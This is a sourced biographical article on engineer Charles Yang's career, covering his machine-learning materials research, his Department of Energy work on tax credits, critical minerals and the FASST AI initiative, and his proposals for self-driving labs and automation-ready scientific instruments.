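# Charles Yang: career and writing on machine learning for science

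## Engineering training, materials research and first writing

Charles Yang is an American engineer who writes about science policy, mainly about what machine learning can do for research and what public institutions must build to use it. He has worked on the subject at a government laboratory, a company that makes AI chips, a federal department and a philanthropy, and few others who write about it have such varied experience. In July 2026 Horizon, which runs public service fellowships for technical people, published an interview with him, *The “AI for Science” opportunity*, to explain the field to engineers it hoped to recruit. Most public information about his career comes from his own accounts and from short biographies on the websites of organisations he has worked with or written for. Scientific papers and a laboratory press release also document his research years.

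Yang worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) from 2018 to 2021, while he studied at the University of California, Berkeley. He then became a machine-learning engineer at SambaNova Systems. In 2023 he moved to the US Department of Energy (DOE), which he left in February 2025, as he recounts in *2 years at DOE*. He then joined Renaissance Philanthropy, a science and technology philanthropy, and by November 2025 he had written on his Bluesky profile that he was also building the Center for Industrial Strategy.

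### The field and its institutions

AI for science is the use of machine learning to predict, design, run or interpret scientific work. Its best-known product is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's folded shape. AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Yang told Horizon that a DOE laboratory started the archive and other federal agencies later funded it. Similarly, AI weather forecasting models learn from decades of measurements by public weather agencies.

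A model of this kind only makes predictions. A self-driving lab, also called an autonomous lab, combines those predictions with physical experiments. Software uses a statistical model of how recipes relate to results to propose a recipe, such as a temperature and a mix of ingredients. Robots make the sample, instruments measure it, and the model uses the measurement to choose the next recipe. Yuanlong Bill Zheng, who led work on such a system for growing materials, describes the same cycle in the University of Chicago's *Fully automated lab system learns to grow materials on its own*. The older method is trial and error by hand, testing one set of conditions at a time, guided by experience and intuition. Berkeley Lab (2025) drew that contrast when it presented AutoBot, its own platform combining robots, measurement and machine learning.

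Despite its name, DOE spends most of its budget, about $25 billion a year by Yang's figures, on the agency that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, works against proliferation and builds naval reactors. Energy programmes received about $5 billion before the infrastructure and climate laws of 2021 and 2022. The department also funds basic science and newer fields such as AI and quantum computing, as Wu and Smith (2026) note in *One Year into the Trump Administration*. It oversees 17 national labs, including Berkeley Lab, where Yang began. The labs grew out of the Manhattan Project. They own equipment too costly for any one university or company, such as supercomputers, particle colliders and high-end microscopes, and let outside researchers use it.

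### Berkeley and the materials papers

Yang holds a B.S. and an M.S. in electrical engineering and computer science from UC Berkeley, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Charles Yang*. His early papers list him in the university's department of mechanical engineering, which may only reflect the research group he had joined. By the end of 2020, his papers listed the electrical engineering department.

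Yang worked on optical materials at Berkeley Lab. The Federation of American Scientists' online biography of him describes the project as a self-driving lab for optical nanomaterials, funded partly by ARPA-E. This Department of Energy agency funds energy technologies too early for private investors, and reported spending $3.68 billion on more than 1,500 projects since 2009 (ARPA-E, 2024). Berkeley Lab announced that two of its scientists, Ravi Prasher and Sean Lubner, would lead its share of an ARPA-E effort to build an AI design tool for optical metamaterials, which are materials whose fine structure gives them unusual effects on light. The grant came from DIFFERENTIATE, a programme for which the Department of Energy had announced $15 million. Prasher and Lubner also supervised Yang's main optical paper. The funder, subject and supervisors are consistent with the biography, but the description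 of the project as a self-driving lab comes only from the biography.

Yang's first papers were on composites, materials that combine two or more simpler ones. In *Using convolutional neural networks to predict composite properties beyond the elastic limit* (2019), Yang, Kim and colleagues trained a neural network to predict stiffness, strength and toughness, which engineers would otherwise calculate with a slow simulation. *Prediction of Composite Microstructure stress-strain curves using convolutional neural network* (2020) extended the prediction to the full stress-strain curve, which shows how a composite stretches under load until it fails. The method compresses each curve into a few numbers, which the network then predicts from the arrangement of the two ingredients. The training data covered only about 10⁻²⁷ per cent of the possible arrangements, yet the average error was under 10 per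 cent of the range of values in the dataset.

The optical paper, *Interpretable Forward and Inverse Design of Particle Spectral Emissivity* (2020), best shows what Yang did at Berkeley Lab. Elzouka, Yang and colleagues wanted to predict a tiny particle's emissivity, which is how much heat radiation it gives off compared with an ideal black body at the same temperature. They also wanted to solve the harder reverse problem of finding a particle that gives off the desired radiation.

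The input described a particle by its material (gold, silicon dioxide or silicon nitride), shape (sphere, cylinder, box or triangular prism), ratio of surface area to volume, and shortest, middle and longest dimensions. The output was either one number, the emissivity averaged over the spectrum at 300 kelvin, or a full spectrum of 400 points. The team computed the emissivity of 15,900 particles from Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, then used half for training and half for testing.

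Training took two steps. The team began with a random forest, which averaged the predictions of 200 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in a predicted value, called a "leaf". The forest is more accurate than a single tree, but its averaged prediction can't be traced back along a single path. The team therefore generated nearly two million more hypothetical particles at random, used the forest to predict their emissivity, and trained one large tree on these predictions and the original data. This tree was nearly as accurate as the forest and still readable.

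That structure solves the reverse problem. The user picks the leaf closest to the desired radiation and traces the branch back to the top, and the answers to the questions along the way form a set of design rules. When the team asked for a particle whose emission peaks at a wavelength of 7.5 micrometres, the rules specified gold and a narrow range for the longest dimension, with only loose limits on the rest. This agrees with the physics, because waves of electrons on a small piece of gold produce a peak at a wavelength roughly twice its longest dimension. Silicon dioxide radiates from its whole volume, and its ratio of surface area to volume mattered most.

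The team measured error as the gap between predicted and simulated emissivity, divided by the simulated value:

|ε(model) − ε(simulation)| / ε(simulation)

For full spectra they used the corresponding ratio of areas. Errors stayed below 10 per cent and were mostly below 5. One exact simulation took about 12 hours of processor time, and the team assumed that a conventional design search needs about 1,000 of them. Their tree gave an approximate answer for a full spectrum in about half a minute, which would make it more than a million times faster. Prasher gave a lower figure, "at least two to three orders of magnitude", in Berkeley Lab's *A Machine Learning Solution for Designing Materials with Desired Optical Properties* (2020). The larger figure leaves out the time needed to produce the training data. If every one of the 15,900 particles took 12 hours, the dataset used about as much processor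 time as sixteen conventional searches, so the method saves time only for someone with many design problems of the same kind.

The study was entirely computational. The team checked its designs with the same simulation that had produced the training data, and left tests on real particles to future work. The study therefore documents the modelling half of a self-driving lab, but not the robotic half. According to the acknowledgements, the funding came from Berkeley Lab's internal research fund, not ARPA-E. Lubner's group later worked on real objects, and the publication list on Boston University's *Machine Learning* page includes a 2024 paper on the inverse design of surfaces cut by a fast laser.

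These papers are clearly by this Charles Yang and not by others with the same name, such as a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania. Yang's website lists both the optical paper and the second composites paper, and Berkeley Lab named him among its scientists. An early version of the optical paper, by Mahmoud Elzouka and colleagues in February 2020, gives him both a Berkeley Lab and a UC Berkeley address. Yang wrote the core machine-learning code for that paper and tested the reverse-design method, while Elzouka ran the simulations and built the dataset. The idea came from Elzouka, Lubner and Prasher.

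Newer work has overtaken these results. In *An Agentic Framework for Autonomous Metamaterial Modeling and Inverse Design*, Lu, Malof and Padilla (2025) built an AI agent that takes a desired spectrum and develops the predictive model by itself, a task Yang did in 2020. A self-driving optics lab at Sandia National Laboratories has run 300 real experiments in about five hours, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Self-Driving Lab Finds Strategy for Light Control*.

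### ML4Sci and SambaNova

During his master's degree, Yang also wrote a newsletter, ML4Sci (short for "machine learning for science"), which collected uses of machine learning in research and engineering. In September 2020, Charlie You interviewed him on a podcast for machine-learning engineers. The show notes to You (2020), *Charles Yang*, give a fair idea of his interests at the time. Their reading list includes papers from DeepMind and Salesforce on protein folding, two from Google on weather forecasting, one on speeding up simulations more than a billionfold, and one that applied a language-processing method to the text of materials-science papers. In most of these, as in Yang's own research, a model predicts something that would otherwise require a slow calculation or a costly experiment.

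One topic was the "ImageNet moment" for science. ImageNet is the large collection of labelled photographs on which neural networks overtook older methods of image recognition in 2012, and an "ImageNet moment" is the point at which a whole field changes its tools. Much of the rest concerned people and institutions: "bilingual scientists", who know both machine learning and a science; private against public research; open access to papers; and "SOTA chasing", the pursuit of record benchmark scores for their own sake. No heading mentions robots or automated laboratories, although he had been doing the Berkeley Lab work for two years. He seems to have begun stressing physical instruments later. In 2026 he told Horizon that his time in philanthropy had led him to views on science infrastructure and instruments "quite different from where I began".

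After Berkeley he worked at SambaNova Systems, which makes AI hardware, until he moved to DOE in 2023. By his own account he built applications on the company's custom chips and worked on one project with national-lab funding. His Federation of American Scientists biography describes the company as a "unicorn", a start-up worth more than a billion dollars, and a July 2026 headline on SambaNova's news page put its value at $11 billion. By April 2022 his interests were shifting, and he wrote on his personal website that he was thinking about supply chains, "state capacity" (a government's ability to carry out its decisions) and how to be effective inside large political bureaucracies. He later told Horizon that he had loved the start-up but saw too few technologists working on public projects.

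### The Federation of American Scientists and the power-grid memo

Yang has written for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science-policy organisation in Washington, as an outside author. His FAS author page lists two memos, one on the power grid from 2021 and one on self-driving labs from January 2024. FAS published both through its Day One Project, which helps people in science and technology turn ideas into policy proposals. No source shows that he held a staff post or fellowship at FAS. The page still describes him as a master's student, and the grid memo carries a notice that its views are the author's and not the project's.

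Yang (2021) addressed *Building Back with a Cleaner Power Grid for America*, a memo dated March 2021, to the new Biden administration. Because wind and sun do not supply power on demand, Yang recommends pursuing two remedies together. The first is to shift demand to hours when power is plentiful, using smart thermostats, batteries, and electric cars that can return power to the grid. The second is to connect the country's separate regional grids so that a region with a surplus can supply one that is short. To support building more transmission, he notes that California was switching off growing amounts of renewable power, about half of it because the lines could not carry it away. He also argues that imports from other grids could have eased the rolling blackouts that the February 2021 winter storm caused in Texas.

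The administration could do some of this alone, chiefly by having federal regulators and the White House climate office coordinate projects that cross state lines. The rest needed Congress. Yang wanted tax credits and loans for new transmission lines, and an amendment to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which obliges utilities to buy power from certain "qualifying facilities". The amendment would widen that definition to cover storage and reductions in demand, so that a household could earn money by charging its car at the right hour. He wanted Congress to set the definition because the federal energy commission had done so itself in 2020, in a way that hurt storage projects.

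His budget request is the weakest part of the memo. He asked for $500 million more for three DOE offices, including ARPA-E, and called this a rise of more than 10 per cent for each, "not a dramatic departure" from recent increases. He did not make clear whether the offices would share the sum or each receive it. If each received it, ARPA-E's increase would have been twice its average annual spending of about $250 million, based on the agency's own total of $3.68 billion since 2009. He barely mentions machine learning, his own field, beyond remarking that grid operators increasingly use AI to keep the system stable and plan ahead.

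## Work at the Department of Energy, 2023 to 2025

Yang went to Washington in 2023 to test the theory that technical people with some drive could make a difference inside a federal bureaucracy, especially while it was changing quickly. Congress had recently passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which supports clean energy largely through tax credits. In his February 2025 essay, Yang's own assessment was that the theory had been "validated in full".

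The infrastructure law of 2021 and the Inflation Reduction Act had also given DOE a group of offices for getting factories and power projects built. Yang calls them the department's "industrial policy" arm. Industrial policy is the use of government grants, loans, tax credits or purchases to build up chosen industries. Yang worked in one of the new offices, Manufacturing and Energy Supply Chains. In December 2023 DOE set up another office, for critical and emerging technologies, and he became involved in its work because colleagues knew of his background in AI. He writes that he spent 2024 doing two jobs for one salary.

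### Tax credits and mineral prices

The largest item in his first portfolio was a $10 billion investment tax credit, which officials call 48C after its section of the tax code. A company that spends $100 million on a qualifying plant can take up to $30 million off its tax bill if it pays prevailing wages and takes on apprentices. The credit covers factories that make or recycle clean energy equipment, plants that process critical minerals (materials such as lithium and cobalt, whose supply is at risk), and industrial sites that cut their greenhouse gas emissions by at least a fifth.

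Congress capped the total value of the credits, so companies had to compete for them. According to the Department of Energy's *Qualifying Advanced Energy Project Credit (48C)*, a company submitted a short concept paper and then a full application, reviewers scored the application, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) allocated the credits with help from Yang's office. Congress also reserved at least $4 billion for places that had lost coal mines or coal plants. In the second round, companies submitted more than 800 concept papers seeking nearly $40 billion (IRS, 2024), but only $6 billion was available to divide among uses such as battery materials and cleaner steel.

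Yang writes that he "created the portfolio and allocation strategy" for the whole $10 billion. He told Horizon, more modestly, that he had "helped deploy" the money. DOE's account confirms the sums and his office's role, but the claims about his own part come only from him. It is not yet clear how well the strategy worked. The IRS allocated about $4 billion to over 100 projects in March 2024 and $6 billion to over 140 in January 2025. Each company then has two years to meet the certification requirements and another two to bring its plant into service, or it forfeits the credit, so some second-round plants have until about 2029 to open.

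A second credit, 45X, pays companies that produce critical minerals about a tenth of their production costs, so its value depends on which costs the tax authorities count. A refiner that spends $50 on ore and $50 on processing it gets $5 if only the processing counts and $10 if the ore counts too. Yang says he set out DOE's position on this credit and that the IRS adopted it in its final rules, "effectively doubling" what mineral processors receive. His claim is plausible, because DOE has told the Senate that it supplies analysis and technical expertise to the Treasury and the IRS on tax policy, but no outside source confirms it. Yang warns in the same essay that anyone who relies on the news will misjudge who was behind a change in a tax credit.

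Neither credit helps much if a refiner can't sell its output for more than it costs to make. In April 2024, DOE published the *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Critical Materials Market Dynamics* in the Federal Register, asking the public what to do about this and listing Yang as the contact for questions. One option it raised was a contract for difference. Suppose DOE guarantees a refiner $20 a kilogram and the market price falls to $14. The refiner sells at $14 and DOE pays the other $6. If the price rises to $25, DOE pays nothing. Yang described a version of this in *Demand-Side Financing for Critical Minerals*, a 2025 proposal. The guarantee can help a producer even before DOE pays anything, because a producer with a dependable price can sign sales contracts and borrow against them.

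About 110 companies and organisations answered the request for information. The Department of Energy's *Critical Materials Market Dynamics Request for Information Preliminary Findings* (2024) reported price swings of up to fivefold, which respondents blamed mainly on foreign producers that sold below cost and flooded the market. Mineral developers, buyers and think tanks favoured price support. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) had published a similar price-floor proposal in July, so the idea was not Yang's alone. SAFE, an energy-security group, objected, telling DOE that price support would not be a complete solution and could have unintended consequences. Resources' *Can Price Floors Fix America's Rare Earth Problem* points out that the cost is also open-ended, since a guarantee moves the risk of low prices from companies to taxpayers.

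*DOE weighs financial lifelines for mineral projects facing off with China* (Northey, 2024) reported in August 2024 that the department was considering price floors, contracts to offset low prices and loan guarantees. By December it had dropped the idea of offsetting prices, according to a senior official cited in *Biden officials nix price support to counter China's mineral dominance* (Northey, 2024). This confirms the outline of Yang's account that he "(almost) created" a price-support programme. He adds that political appointees cancelled it at the last minute, after he had worked nights and weekends on it, and that a plan was ready if the Trump administration wanted one. That administration gave a price floor to one rare-earth company, MP Materials, in July 2025. By January 2026 administration officials were telling mining executives not to expect more, according to Mining Weekly's *US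 moves away from critical mineral price floors, sources say* (2026).

### FASST and the other AI work

Yang's second portfolio centred on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST), a plan to build AI capability through the national labs. Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced it on 7 May 2024. He asked the audience to imagine something like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry" (quoted in Axios, *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*, 2024).

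Under the plan, DOE would put the labs' scientific data into a form that AI models could learn from, build larger and more efficient AI supercomputers, develop trustworthy models, and apply them to science, energy and national security. In September, DOE asked for public comment, again with Yang as the contact. Officials wanted to know which data to prepare first, how small companies could get time on the supercomputers, and how to test models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. DOE later reopened the comment period until February 2025 in its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024), citing "overwhelming public interest".

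Yang writes that he "launched" FASST. His biography at Renaissance Philanthropy uses the weaker phrase "helped stand up", which fits the evidence better. Turk made the announcement, and Helena Fu directed the technologies office and signed both notices. Fu also told senators that Charles McMillan, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, had come out of retirement to work on the AI initiative with DOE and the labs. The notices show, however, that Yang had responsibility in the public consultation.

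Fu was speaking at a hearing on 12 September 2024, the day DOE published its request for comment. The transcript is in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025). The committee's chairman, Joe Manchin, and Senator Lisa Murkowski had introduced a bill to authorise FASST, with research hubs at the labs and a programme for evaluating AI's security risks. AMD, Intel and other hardware makers supported the bill and had an obvious interest in selling to FASST. Fu called FASST "proposed", and DOE was still using that word in December. Yang had helped to launch a plan, with a roadmap and a consultation, for labs and computers that DOE already owned.

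Manchin also pressed Fu on electricity, saying that 40 gigawatts of generation on the largest eastern grid might retire by 2030, with only 30 gigawatts of equivalent capacity to replace it. Fu answered that DOE had just opened a website for companies that wanted to work with it on the problem, and that it could offer grants, loans, tax credits and technical help. Yang says he drafted DOE's strategy for data-centre demand that summer and helped set up its response team. The timing fits Yang's account, but Fu did not say who had written the strategy.

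The evidence for several smaller projects also comes from his own account. He ran a seminar to teach AI to staff in the energy offices. According to his Renaissance biography, he also organised a hackathon on using AI to speed up environmental permitting. DOE has since pursued the same idea with PermitAI, which its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) describes as a set of tools for searching and summarising 120,000 environmental review documents. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing PermitAI with DOE's policy office, so the project doesn't confirm his part in the hackathon.

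Yang also lists three reports among his work: one on mapping critical minerals, one on a workshop about self-driving labs, and one on AI for energy, which President Biden's executive order on AI had required. According to Benes (2024), in *Enhancing NEPA Practice with AI*, the AI report appeared in April 2024 and dealt with near-term uses, while the national labs published a companion report on ten-year challenges. Yang thinks the content of a government report often matters less than getting the whole agency to agree on it. Every office has to sign off, and when a 2023 report on supply chains was running late, his office's special assistant, a junior political appointee, went to the remaining offices to hurry them along.

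### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

In November 2025, the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme to speed up science with AI. Yang told Horizon that his work with the 17 labs "served as the predecessor" to it. Both efforts use the labs' data and supercomputers to build scientific AI models. Yang says Genesis goes further in connecting AI agents to physical experiments, including autonomous labs and the labs' large shared instruments. FASST is therefore a predecessor in its aims, but it is harder to establish whether the people who designed Genesis worked from the FASST plans.

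In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) published the first selections for Genesis, more than 130 projects at universities, companies and national labs. One at Carnegie Mellon University is for running experiments across many autonomous labs at once, and several others use AI to find or separate critical minerals, the subject of Yang's first portfolio. DOE cautioned that selection did not commit it to funding a project. Horizon put the funding announced by that month at "hundreds of millions" of dollars.

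### Lessons about bureaucracy

Much of Yang's February 2025 essay is about rules that get in the way of their own purpose. In his best example, he wanted companies to answer questions about energy supply chains through an online form, so that their replies would go straight into a spreadsheet. DOE usually collected PDFs by email. But the Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to clear public forms with the White House budget office, to avoid duplication. Yang's team therefore called its Microsoft Forms "online portals", and lawyers took nine months to make sure the forms would not trigger a review.

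DOE documents support part of this account, though the nine-month figure is Yang's own. The *Request for Information on Clean Energy Supply Chain Analysis*, dated 26 April 2024, has "online portals" for twelve groups of technologies, with links to Microsoft Forms. For the minerals request a week earlier, companies still had to email a Word or PDF file of no more than ten pages. DOE named no contact person in the supply chain request, but it gave the same email address that had appeared beside Yang's name in the minerals notice.

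His second example is a contract for supply-chain data. Colleagues told him a competitive contract would take six months, so he tried to join other offices' existing contracts, which he thought would be quicker and save money through a larger order. Budget disputes between offices stopped him. Almost a year later, he got what he calls "half-assed data access" another way. He blames the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984. He says it tries to promote competition by prescribing a process, and that this slows agencies down and invites lawsuits.

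The third case is a deadline meant to speed up approvals. A hydropower dam needs a state's approval under the Clean Water Act, and the state has at most one year to decide. At a private meeting that Yang hosted, a developer told him that the company never relied on this deadline. As the year ran out, it withdrew and resubmitted its application because it did not want to be the first to test the rule in court. This is one developer's remark, reported second-hand, but it illustrates why Yang doubts that Congress can make an agency faster by setting a deadline without changing the agency's duties or budget.

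The rules have a stronger defence than Yang allows. Forms take up the public's time, not that of the agency that sends them out. On the page where Yang's minerals notice begins, the Education Department was renewing a form under the Paperwork Reduction Act. It had to ask whether it needed the information and estimate the burden, which it put at 118,360 responses a year taking 14,794 hours, or seven and a half minutes each. Yang's supply-chain request invited companies to rate risks for components of 20 technologies in nine categories, and a reviewer could fairly have asked how long that would take.

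Competition rules protect companies that do not already have a government contract. Yang's shortcut would have given more work to an existing supplier without letting rivals bid. The shortcut also caused much of his delay, and he admits he should have accepted the six months. Similar safeguards mattered in his tax-credit work, where most applicants were bound to lose. DOE gave companies rejected in the first round written explanations and offered them a short call. Without scored reviews and explanations, they would have had little reason to believe the choice was fair. Yang's most convincing case remains the nine months of legal work on a voluntary survey, which the need for such safeguards does not justify.

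Yang wants managers to have power over human resources departments in hiring. After almost two years at DOE he earned less than in his first job out of college, which he blames mostly on personnel staff denying managers flexibility over pay. He thinks agencies avoid risk because Congress and the press magnify every failure for partisan ends, not because agencies are risk-averse by nature.

Yang praises the Biden administration for its infrastructure and manufacturing laws but harshly criticises its appointees. He writes that the White House had "shockingly few people with actual experience in a federal agency", and that too many senior appointees were lawyers and consultants who did not understand how companies make decisions. The loss of the price-support programme may have made him more critical.

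He was no happier with the start of the Trump administration, although he liked that the new energy secretary, Chris Wright, was an engineer. In February 2025 the administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, dismissed DOE employees who were on probation. Yang explains that this status covers recent recruits and staff who have just been promoted or changed roles. He writes that "all of the best people I worked with at DOE were fired", while the entrenched officials the cuts were supposed to target stayed.

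Resignations reduced the workforce far more than dismissals did. Wu and Smith found that 21 per cent of DOE's staff left between mid-January and early June 2025, and that 19 per cent of staff left through a scheme that paid them for some months after they agreed to resign. The infrastructure offices, which included Yang's, lost 55 per cent of their staff. In November 2025 DOE dissolved his old supply-chain office and moved its programmes elsewhere.

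The departures also made the procedures he disliked harder to get through. Wu and Smith report that DOE lost contracting staff with decades of experience, and about half of the field lawyers who ran contracts and oversaw the labs. Heatmap's *The Department of Energy Is Spending a Tiny Fraction of Its Money* reports that the department paid out 2 per cent of its available money in fiscal year 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. It attributes the fall partly to political upheaval and partly to the amount of money each remaining employee had to manage.

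## Proposals for self-driving labs and new instruments

After DOE, Yang became a fellow at Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that Tom Kalil founded and leads. It raises money from philanthropists for time-limited funds, each with an expert in charge and a specific idea for advancing a field. According to its *Programs* page, it also runs supporting programmes, including a call for new scientific datasets that it launched with the British government's science department. Renaissance Philanthropy's *$268 million raised for its programs and funds* gives a total of more than $533 million for its first two years, but this includes $265 million "unlocked" for other organisations.

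Yang had started this work by October 2025, when Renaissance Philanthropy held a workshop on instruments for autonomous labs. The Sloan Foundation's grant record, *Renaissance Philanthropy Fund*, names him and gives the workshop's purpose, which provides outside confirmation of this part of his work. Renaissance Philanthropy's biography of him says only that he supports its AI for Science portfolio.

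His position in late 2026 is less certain. The latest evidence is from July, when Horizon introduced him as working at Renaissance Philanthropy. He spoke of its new fellowship programme as current work but used the past tense for his projects on autonomous labs, which had included the workshop, a white paper and help for new lab platforms. He may have finished those projects, and his focus appears to have moved from instruments to recruitment.

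### Requests for federal money

Yang (2024) argued for self-driving labs in *Automating Scientific Discovery*, a memo that the Federation of American Scientists published on 31 January 2024. He wrote that microscopes have improved enormously, but graduate students still make and test new materials by hand. In the 1970s, a researcher looking for what became statins, the cholesterol drugs, also worked by hand, testing 3,800 cultures over a year. Drug companies now spend millions on machines for such work. Materials research is further from a predictable profit, so Yang wanted the government to show that automation pays before expecting companies to invest.

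Yang made three funding proposals. ARPA-E would run a $30 million challenge, giving six teams $5 million each over four years to build and test a self-driving lab. A new research organisation would spend $18 million over five years on open-source hardware and software, perhaps with help from DOE's charitable foundation. The national labs would get $50 million over five years for self-driving labs that outside scientists could use. Yang was working at DOE at the time, so most of this money would have come from his employer.

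In the memo, Yang defines self-driving labs narrowly. He explicitly excludes an AI model trained on simulations, even if someone later makes the best material it predicts. His own 2020 study of heat-radiating particles does not qualify under this definition.

In *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs*, an August 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Yang proposed an $80 million programme at DOE's Office of Science to build self-driving labs at the national labs. Several labs had started small projects with internal money, but DOE had no programme to expand them. He wanted the White House science office to use the Materials Genome Initiative to bring together equipment makers, robotics companies, scientists and AI developers, and to set out a list of grand challenges. He also urged Congress to pass the DOE AI Act, which would build AI capability through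 the department and its labs.

Two federal programmes had appeared since Yang's memo: $40 million from ARPA-E for finding chemical catalysts, and $100 million from the research arm of the CHIPS programme for semiconductor materials. Yang asked the administration to spend this money quickly and choose strong teams. He contrasted the two programmes with more than $500 million in Canada. The comparison is a little unfair to the United States, because only the Canadian figure includes private investment.

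Some of these requests have since been at least partly met. The ARPA-E programme is larger than the challenge Yang proposed in 2024, though it covers only catalysts. In December 2025 the energy secretary opened a $47 million automated laboratory system, built by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes it as part of the Genesis Mission. The system is the closest match to what Yang wanted for the national labs, and it alone cost more than half of the $80 million.

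The larger funding announcements are harder to count as uptake of Yang's proposals. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported $320 million from DOE for AI-for-science projects, mostly at national labs. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers commitments from more than 15 agencies. Both sums pay for AI in science generally, and only some of the money will go to robots. The Genesis Mission is also based on an executive order, not the DOE AI Act. The open-source hardware organisation and White House consortium that Yang proposed have no obvious counterpart, although federal work on technical standards now partly overlaps with them.

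### The missing kind of company

Meanwhile, Yang surveyed private companies in *The Lab Automation Startup Ecosystem*, a post in his newsletter The Republic of Science. He sorted them by what they sell and named a difficulty for each.

| What the company sells | Examples | The difficulty, according to Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries from its own automated lab | Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs | It pays for the lab and also bears the risk that a discovery fails commercially |
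| Remote use of an automated lab | Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos | Human technicians often still do part of the work out of sight |
| Software that coordinates existing equipment | Benchling Connect, Atinary | File formats and controls differ between makers and keep changing |
| Automated units for a customer's own lab | Opentrons, Chemspeed | Most units handle liquids, and the customer must add tools to make and measure materials |
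| Robots that operate ordinary instruments | Medra AI, Zeon Systems | Robots may not yet be dexterous, reliable or cheap enough |

His last category was automation-native instruments, which are scientific instruments designed from the start for software and robots to operate. He put a question mark under "Example Companies". He argued that all the other businesses are working around equipment designed for a person at a bench. He doubted that general-purpose robots would improve fast enough to solve this problem, but even if they did, he argued, robot companies would still benefit from instruments that are easier to control. He conceded that new hardware is slow to develop and offers low returns at first.

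In *Antitrust & the Science Instrument Industry*, Yang argues that nobody had filled the gap because a few large companies, among them Thermo Fisher, Danaher, Agilent and Bruker, have bought up many of the smaller ones. He admits that size helps, because customers need advice before they buy and engineers to install and repair the equipment. But instruments earn thin margins, and the better profits come from supplies and complete packages, so makers have a reason to keep customers tied to their own products. Yang doesn't expect competition law to change much. When Agilent bought Varian in 2010, the Federal Trade Commission made the companies give up several product lines, which went to Bruker. He would prefer a start-up that takes on the whole industry, as Anduril has tried to do in defence.

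### The call for automation-native instruments

In February 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy published *On the Need for Autonomous Science Instruments*, with Yang as lead author. More than 25 researchers from the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan supported it. According to the paper's press release, *Unlocking the AI for Science Revolution* (2026), public and private investors had committed nearly $2 billion to autonomous labs in 2025, yet researchers still had to "hack" their equipment to work with robots. The paper sets three requirements for new instruments, which can be illustrated with an electron microscope, an instrument that can cost several million dollars.

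The first requirement is open data and software control. Thermo Fisher markets "automated electron microscopy", but Yang writes that a lab wanting to automate anything must buy a licence for the company's API, which lets outside software control the microscope. Researchers at his workshop said some makers encrypt their instruments' data so that only the makers' own programs can read it. Some researchers had spent 9 to 18 months writing software just to get their instruments to communicate. With an open microscope, a lab's own program could choose where to look, take the image and read the raw data without a further licence.

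Outside evidence supports the complaint. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for a common language between AI agents and instruments, cites the A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory at Berkeley whose software controls 28 devices of 16 types through hand-coded adapters. Pinkard and Norlin, in *The missing data for intelligent scientific instruments*, raise a problem that open formats wouldn't solve. Most instruments discard the record of what the operator did, from which AI could learn how an expert runs an experiment or fixes a fault.

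The second requirement, "Design-for-Automation", concerns the instrument's physical shape. An electron microscope normally needs a vacuum, so a person fixes the sample to a small holder and loads it into a chamber. A robot would need a holder it can grip, a door that opens on command and some way to tell that the sample is in place. Scientific American reports that in the A-Lab's early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

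The third is modularity, which means a lab should be able to change the microscope's detector, or connect the microscope to another company's sample-preparation station, without rebuilding everything around it. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, explains that if software can't rearrange the equipment, AI can only vary the settings of a largely fixed experiment. That is enough for improving a known recipe but not for open-ended discovery.

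The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, has been working toward similar goals. In *Towards a composable, modular laboratory ecosystem for autonomous materials research and development*, Joress, DeCost and colleagues (2026) attribute the high cost of autonomous labs to one-off engineering and propose shared standards so that labs can combine parts from many makers. According to NIST's *Towards a Best Practice Guide for Designing Equipment for Autonomous Materials R&D*, the agency scheduled a two-day workshop for August 2026 to draft advice for equipment designers. Renaissance Philanthropy said in February that it was planning a fund to develop new instruments. Several people who endorsed the paper would gain from its success, including the head of Ginkgo, which sells modular lab automation.

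### Could the old instruments do the job?

A materials scientist who commented on *The Lab Automation Startup Ecosystem* thought Yang was underestimating how hard it is to make competitive hardware. The commenter argued that Bruker could add a programming interface to its X-ray diffractometers, which identify crystals by how they scatter X-rays, far more easily than a newcomer could build a diffractometer from scratch. The commenter also thought established makers have a greater advantage with more advanced instruments.

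Yang agreed that the barrier was high, but his proposal was much smaller than replacing the industry. He said he had been thinking of attachments that would let robots use cheap existing equipment, along with better software. He added that established companies eventually adapt or lose their place. Because such tools offer more data at lower quality, he left open whether they would win commercial trust or remain a hobby for open-source enthusiasts.

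Established instrument makers know what automation requires. Thermo Fisher publishes a guide to automation-ready instruments that covers robotic access, long unattended runs and the API. So the commenter is probably right about what these companies can do. Yang's stronger point is about their incentives, since a company that can charge for access to its API has little reason to give it away.

AI may weaken that incentive by working around closed software. *Owl-AuraID 1.0* (2026) describes an AI agent that operates several kinds of instrument through the manufacturers' on-screen controls, as a person would, so it needs no API. *Born-Qualified* (2026) argues that labs can't afford to keep replacing specialised equipment and should use language models to translate between the controls and data formats they already have. The AI company Anthropic and the Janelia Research Campus have a framework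 for connecting instruments, called the Model Hardware Standard. In a test of it at Carnegie Mellon University, a team that used to need months to set up an experiment completed one in hours, according to Goodlede's *AI system helps lab devices 'talk' with each other*, a summary of a Nature News report.

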